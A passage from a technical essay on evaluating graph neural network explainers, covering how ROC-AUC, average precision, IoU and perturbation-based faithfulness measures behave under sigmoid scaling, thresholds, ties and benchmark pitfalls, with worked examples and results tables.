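The protocol has no sigmoid, but evaluation software may apply one automatically. A simple test is to change the temperature T and recompute the ROC-AUC, which must not change. If it does, the cause is rounding, unless the code also uses a threshold or a fixed grid of cut-offs. A drop at low temperatures suggests that large gradients have saturated at 1, and a drop at high temperatures suggests that small ones have rounded to 0.5.

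When a library applies the sigmoid internally, the evaluator cannot set T directly but can multiply every score by a constant c, which has the same effect as dividing T by c. Powers of two, such as 1,024, are convenient because multiplying by them changes only a number's exponent and introduces no rounding.

Suppose three house edges have gradients of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two background edges have 0.2 and 0.1. The ROC-AUC is 1. Multiplying the gradients by 1,024 raises all five above 100. A function that computes ROC-AUC exactly still returns 1, but one that applies a sigmoid to values outside the range from 0 to 1 turns all five into 1 and returns 0.5. Several constants, both large and small, are worth trying because a problem may appear with one and not another.

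Passing the test does not prove that the ranking is intact, because a threshold can keep the score stable by removing most of the order. In the earlier seven-edge example, seven distinct gradients became two distinct scores at T = 1. Counting the distinct scores before and after processing reveals this loss.

### An example of a results row

The numbers below are invented but consistent with each other. The evaluator retrained the network ten times on BA-Shapes and explained 60 nodes in each network, excluding none. The evaluator computed gradients of the log-odds, added the gradients for the two directions of each edge, and ranked edges by the signed sum. The candidates are the 739 edges in each node's computation graph, and edges of neighbouring houses count as background.

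| Explainer | ROC-AUC (95% interval over networks) | Standard deviation over nodes | Tied pairs | Average precision | Precision in top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.97) | 0.08 | 1.2% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Random scores | 0.50 (0.49 to 0.51) | 0.12 | 0% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The 1.2% of tied pairs could move the first score by at most 0.006, so ties do not explain its lead over random scores. The last two columns show that half of the six highest-ranked edges do not belong to the house, which the ROC-AUC of 0.94 does not reveal.

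### Compared with averaging over temperatures

Wang and colleagues dealt with the unstable scores by applying a threshold and averaging the ROC-AUC over many temperatures. That average still includes the effects of rounding. Rounding only creates ties, which can lower the score of a perfect ranking and raise the score of a completely reversed one. Averaging therefore tends to make very good and very bad explainers look more alike.

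The protocol gives a score of 1 to gradients that rank every house edge above all other edges. Averaging their scores over sigmoid temperatures can give a lower result, which can depend on the temperature range chosen, as in an earlier example. The protocol also treats gradients and masks alike.

### Precision when ground-truth edges are rare

Even a correctly computed ROC-AUC can mislead about what a user would see. Suppose an explainer ranks 14 background edges first, then all six house edges, then the other 719 background edges. Each house edge outranks 719 of the 733 background edges, so the ROC-AUC is 0.98. But a user who looked at only the ten highest-ranked edges would see no house edges.

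Precision is the share of selected edges that are ground truth, and recall is the share of ground-truth edges that the selection contains. Lowering a cut-off through the ranking traces a precision–recall curve. A common estimate of the area under it is average precision, which records the precision at the rank of each ground-truth edge and averages the results. In the example, the house edges occupy ranks 15 to 20, so average precision is

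(1/15 + 2/16 + 3/17 + 4/18 + 5/19 + 6/20) / 6 = 0.19

Random scores have an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5, but with six house edges among 739, their expected average precision is about 0.016. An average precision of 0.19 is therefore much better than chance, although it is poor for a user. Background edges that rank below every ground-truth edge don't affect average precision, so adding thousands of distant edges with zero gradients would inflate ROC-AUC but not average precision.

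Precision among the top k edges is the easiest measure to interpret, because it describes an explanation of the size a user would look at. Setting k to the size of the motif leaks part of the answer, so it is better to report precision at two or three values of k, fixed in advance.

When edges tie at the top-k cutoff, the evaluator should use the expected precision of choosing among them at random, because the software may otherwise take them in storage order. If 36 edges tie for first place, k is six and six of the 36 are house edges, the expected precision is 1/6.

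Like ROC-AUC, average precision and top-k precision depend on order alone.

### Overlap at a cut-off

Another common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of edges in both the explanation and the motif by the number in either. If the explanation consists of the top k edges, IoU depends only on how the scores rank the edges. When k equals the number of edges in the motif, IoU and precision each determine the other. If the motif has six edges and three of the top six are correct, precision is 0.5 and IoU is 3/9, or 0.33.

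If the explanation instead contains every edge that scores above a fixed cut-off, such as 0.5, IoU depends on the scale of the scores. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested how much the cut-off matters for images of skin lesions. Aksoy trained a network to recognise melanoma with 91.75% accuracy and applied seven explanation methods to 500 test images. Aksoy then rescaled each explanation to run from 0 to 1, selected the pixels above a cut-off, and calculated their IoU with the outline of the lesion.

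The table gives average results for five of the methods. XRAI and LIME score whole regions of an image, Grad-CAM uses the network's internal feature maps, and the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients averages over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
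| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranked fourth of the seven methods at a cut-off of 0.3 and first at 0.7. As the cut-off rose, LIME's overlap did not change, while the other methods' overlap fell. A study that used only one cut-off could therefore have recommended either LIME or XRAI, depending on the cut-off it chose.

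Aksoy's solution is AUC-IoU, which calculates IoU at 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve. XRAI scores highest on this measure, 31% higher than LIME and 204% higher than plain Integrated Gradients.

Some of Aksoy's other figures need careful reading. The reported swing of 235.6 percentage points for Integrated Gradients is the gap between two relative differences, since its AUC-IoU is 32.9% below its IoU at a cut-off of 0.3 and 202.7% above its IoU at 0.7. Its IoU fell from 0.090 to 0.020 between those cut-offs, and the method ranked last at all three cut-offs. LIME's AUC-IoU is 10% below its IoU at every cut-off because the cut-offs span only 0.9, so a constant IoU of 0.1565 gives an area of 0.1409.

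AUC-IoU doesn't require a cut-off, but it still depends on how the gradients are scaled. Suppose two house edges have gradients of 1 and 0.03, and two background edges have gradients of 0.01 and 0. An evaluator could score these values directly or replace them with evenly spaced ranks of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

| Measure | Gradients | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 1 | 1 |
| Average precision | 1 | 1 |
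| Precision in top 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IoU at a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUC-IoU | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The order is perfect in both columns, but the gradients get a lower AUC-IoU because one edge has a much larger value than the rest. Like averaging over temperatures, AUC-IoU has the weakness that it depends on how the scores are spread along an arbitrary scale. Overlap among the top k edges is safer for gradients, which often have a few very large values.

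Overlap also depends on the size of the target. Grad-CAM's AUC-IoU rose from 0.046 for small lesions to 0.171 for large ones. Part of that increase could occur without better explanations, because even randomly selected pixels overlap more with a larger lesion. On graphs, by contrast, *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that leading explainers fail when the ground-truth explanation is large. An evaluator with motifs of several sizes should report scores for each size separately, next to a random baseline.

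### Two frameworks from 2026

None of the measures so far tests whether the network's prediction depends on the highlighted edges. *Measuring What Matters* evaluates explanations without ground-truth labels, by changing the graph and observing how the network responds. It compares eight explainers on ten tasks, including BA-Shapes, using about two million explanations.

One of its measures, effective compactness, counts how many edges must be deleted, in descending order of score, to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100. Another, pertinence, is the share of deletion steps at which the explainer's order has reduced the network's output by strictly more than a random order. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores and the network's response.

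A third measure, stability, is how close two explanations of the same prediction are after their score vectors are scaled to the same norm. The table gives the results for edges in node classification.

| Explainer | Pertinence | Deletions needed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.86 | 38.4 | 1.00 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 42.1 | 1.00 |
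| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 42.8 | 0.96 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 61.4 | 0.86 |

Gradient methods did well here, as they did on other tasks. The differences in the number of deletions are small compared with their standard deviations, about 22 to 28. A pertinence below 0.5 does not necessarily mean an explainer is worse than random, because pertinence counts a tie between the two orders as a failure. ROC-AUC gives half credit for ties, so a score of 0.5 does not mean the same thing in the two metrics.

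Stability depends on the values of the scores, so a sigmoid can inflate it. If all absolute gradients at a node are below 0.08, their sigmoid outputs at T = 1 lie between 0.5 and 0.52. Any two such lists have a stability of at least about 0.98, even if they rank the edges in opposite orders.

In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) present AIM, a framework of ten measures for comparing explanations across networks as well as explainers. One measure is the IoU between the explanation's nodes and the planted motif's nodes. Others test whether the prediction stays the same when the explanation's nodes are kept and every other node is kept with probability 0.5, and whether it changes when the explanation's nodes are removed.

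To turn scores into a set of nodes, they rescale the scores to add up to one and discard the lowest-scoring nodes that together hold a share p of the total, so the result depends on the values of the scores. When the ground truth is available, they choose p from nine options to maximise IoU with it. The resulting IoU is the best that any of the nine cut-offs could achieve, so it overstates what a user without labels would get. Choosing p on a separate set of graphs would avoid this.

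One study used three methods to explain a standard GNN on BA-2motifs. Integrated Gradients had an IoU of 0.50, an explainer based on Shapley values (average contributions over different combinations of inputs) had 0.41, and GNNExplainer had 0.25. The study also applied Integrated Gradients to its own network, XGKN, which compares parts of the graph with learned patterns. The IoU was only 0.10, although both networks classified the graphs almost perfectly. The same explainer can therefore get very different scores on similarly accurate networks, which is a good reason to report results for more than one network.

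Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness more directly. They changed edge weights at random, used each explanation to predict the change in the network's output, and averaged the squared error. For gradients, the predicted change is the sum of each gradient multiplied by its weight change, so the gradients must keep their original sign and scale. The errors on BA-Shapes also depended on the kind of weight change.

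| Explainer | Weights changed by up to 0.5 | Edges removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.19 | 1.57 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.26 | 1.29 |
| PGExplainer | 0.25 | 0.68 |

Saliency predicted moderate changes best of the three but removals worst, as one would expect of a derivative taken at the original graph.

### When scores have to act as probabilities

Some tests use each score as the probability of keeping a feature, so a feature with a score of 0.8 stays in the input 80% of the time. The scale of the scores matters a great deal in these tests because higher scores keep more of the input.

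*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows how this distorts comparisons between explanations of language models. It examines two existing measures. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and measures how well the model's output is preserved. Soft comprehensiveness removes words with those probabilities and measures how much the output changes. The table gives soft sufficiency on film reviews and the expected number of words kept.

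| Method | Soft sufficiency | Words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| Saliency | 0.087 | 21 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.032 | 8 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's gradient-based method. Random scoring kept about four times as many words as Saliency, so the model received more of the review.

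To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each score s to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average keep-probability equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ s(i)^α = π, where m is the number of words

Scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 keep a quarter of the words on average. Raising them to the power α, with α at about 0.48, gives 0.64, 0.56, 0.46 and 0.33, which keep half. The order stays the same for any positive α, so the correction does not affect ROC-AUC. Huang and Chan repeat the test for target fractions from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

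When the amount kept was equal across methods, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models tested, as they should. The corrected comprehensiveness measure separated the methods less clearly. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but on one, random scores averaged 0.499, slightly above Saliency's 0.490.

The correction equalises the amount kept, but the scores still depend on scale: halving every score changes the result. Squaring every score has no effect, because the new α is half the old one and cancels the squaring. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so if a threshold has set 700 of 739 edges to zero, no α can keep more than 39 edges, or about 5%.

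The usual sigmoid of absolute gradients would be unsuitable for applying such a test to edges. When gradients are small and T = 1, it gives every edge a keep-probability just over 0.5, so the test would remove about half of the edges almost at random. It would be better to start with each edge's rank divided by the number of edges, then apply Huang and Chan's correction.

### Whether the network uses the motif

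A correct score can still test an explainer poorly if the labels do not match what the network has learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified in benchmarks with planted motifs.

A network may learn a default answer. If every graph contains either motif A or motif B, the network can detect only B and otherwise predict A. An explainer should then not highlight motif A, because the network does not use it. This may explain PGExplainer's low score on BA-2motifs.

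A network may also need only part of a motif, such as the triangle in the house. If the network performs badly, or its architecture forces it to process edges outside the motif, a low score may reflect the network rather than the explainer.

The opposite problem is a motif that is too easy to find. Suppose the explained node belongs to a house and connects the house to the rest of the graph, through a single edge to a node with ten other edges. Ranking all 739 candidate edges by distance from the explained node puts three house edges and the connecting edge in a tie for first place. The other three house edges tie with those ten edges at the next distance, and all remaining edges are further away. This ranking has a ROC-AUC of 0.996 without using the trained network. Its average precision is only about 0.55 if each group of tied edges counts as a single cut-off.

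According to Chaszczewicz, *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that simple baselines such as PageRank, which scores nodes from the graph's links alone, almost always beat more sophisticated explainers on the original synthetic datasets. A results table for BA-Shapes should therefore include rows for distance and random scores. If an explainer does not clearly beat distance, its score is not evidence that it reveals anything about the network.

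Faber and colleagues designed three new benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid these pitfalls. GNNExplainer and another explainer designed for graphs did not perform well on them. Gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did very well on all three. Later comparisons differ on which explainer is best. In *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, SubgraphX did best on newly generated graphs, but gradient-based methods led on three real datasets.

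Tests that delete edges don't need motif labels, but they have two weaknesses. If either of two motifs is enough for a prediction and a graph contains both, removing one leaves the prediction unchanged, even though the network uses both. Deletion can also produce graphs unlike any in the training data, where the network's behaviour may be unrepresentative. For these reasons, Faber and colleagues prefer carefully designed benchmarks with known ground truth. *Measuring What Matters* favours testing the network's own behaviour, because a network may learn patterns that differ from human labels. Reporting both kinds of result is sensible, since a high ROC-AUC with low pertinence would suggest that the explainer finds the motif but the network relies on something else.

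### High scores early in training

An explanation of a network should change when the network changes. Wang and colleagues tested this on BA-Shapes by saving the network at several points during training and explaining each version. For saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, KEC and the linear approximation, ROC-AUC was higher when the network was more accurate. For PGExplainer and GNNExplainer's unthresholded masks, ROC-AUC was already high early in training, when the network still classified nodes poorly.

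Wang and colleagues concluded that these two mask methods may not be sensitive enough to what the network has learned. If an explainer finds the house before the network can recognise one, its score may come mainly from the structure of the graph, as with the distance ranking. Alternatively, the network may have begun to use the house edges before its accuracy improved.

As the network improved, every explainer became less faithful, meaning that it predicted changes in the output less accurately. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poorly trained networks being closer to linear. For gradient methods, agreement with the house edges rose while faithfulness fell, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

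Processing may explain part of the difference between gradients and masks, because Wang and colleagues applied their threshold and temperature average only to the gradient methods in this experiment. A network early in training may have small logits and therefore small gradients. If most of these gradients fell below the threshold, the gradient methods would have scored close to 0.5 however well they ranked the edges, and their scores would have risen as the gradients grew. Ranking the edges by raw gradients and by unprocessed mask values at the same points in training would show how much of the difference remains.
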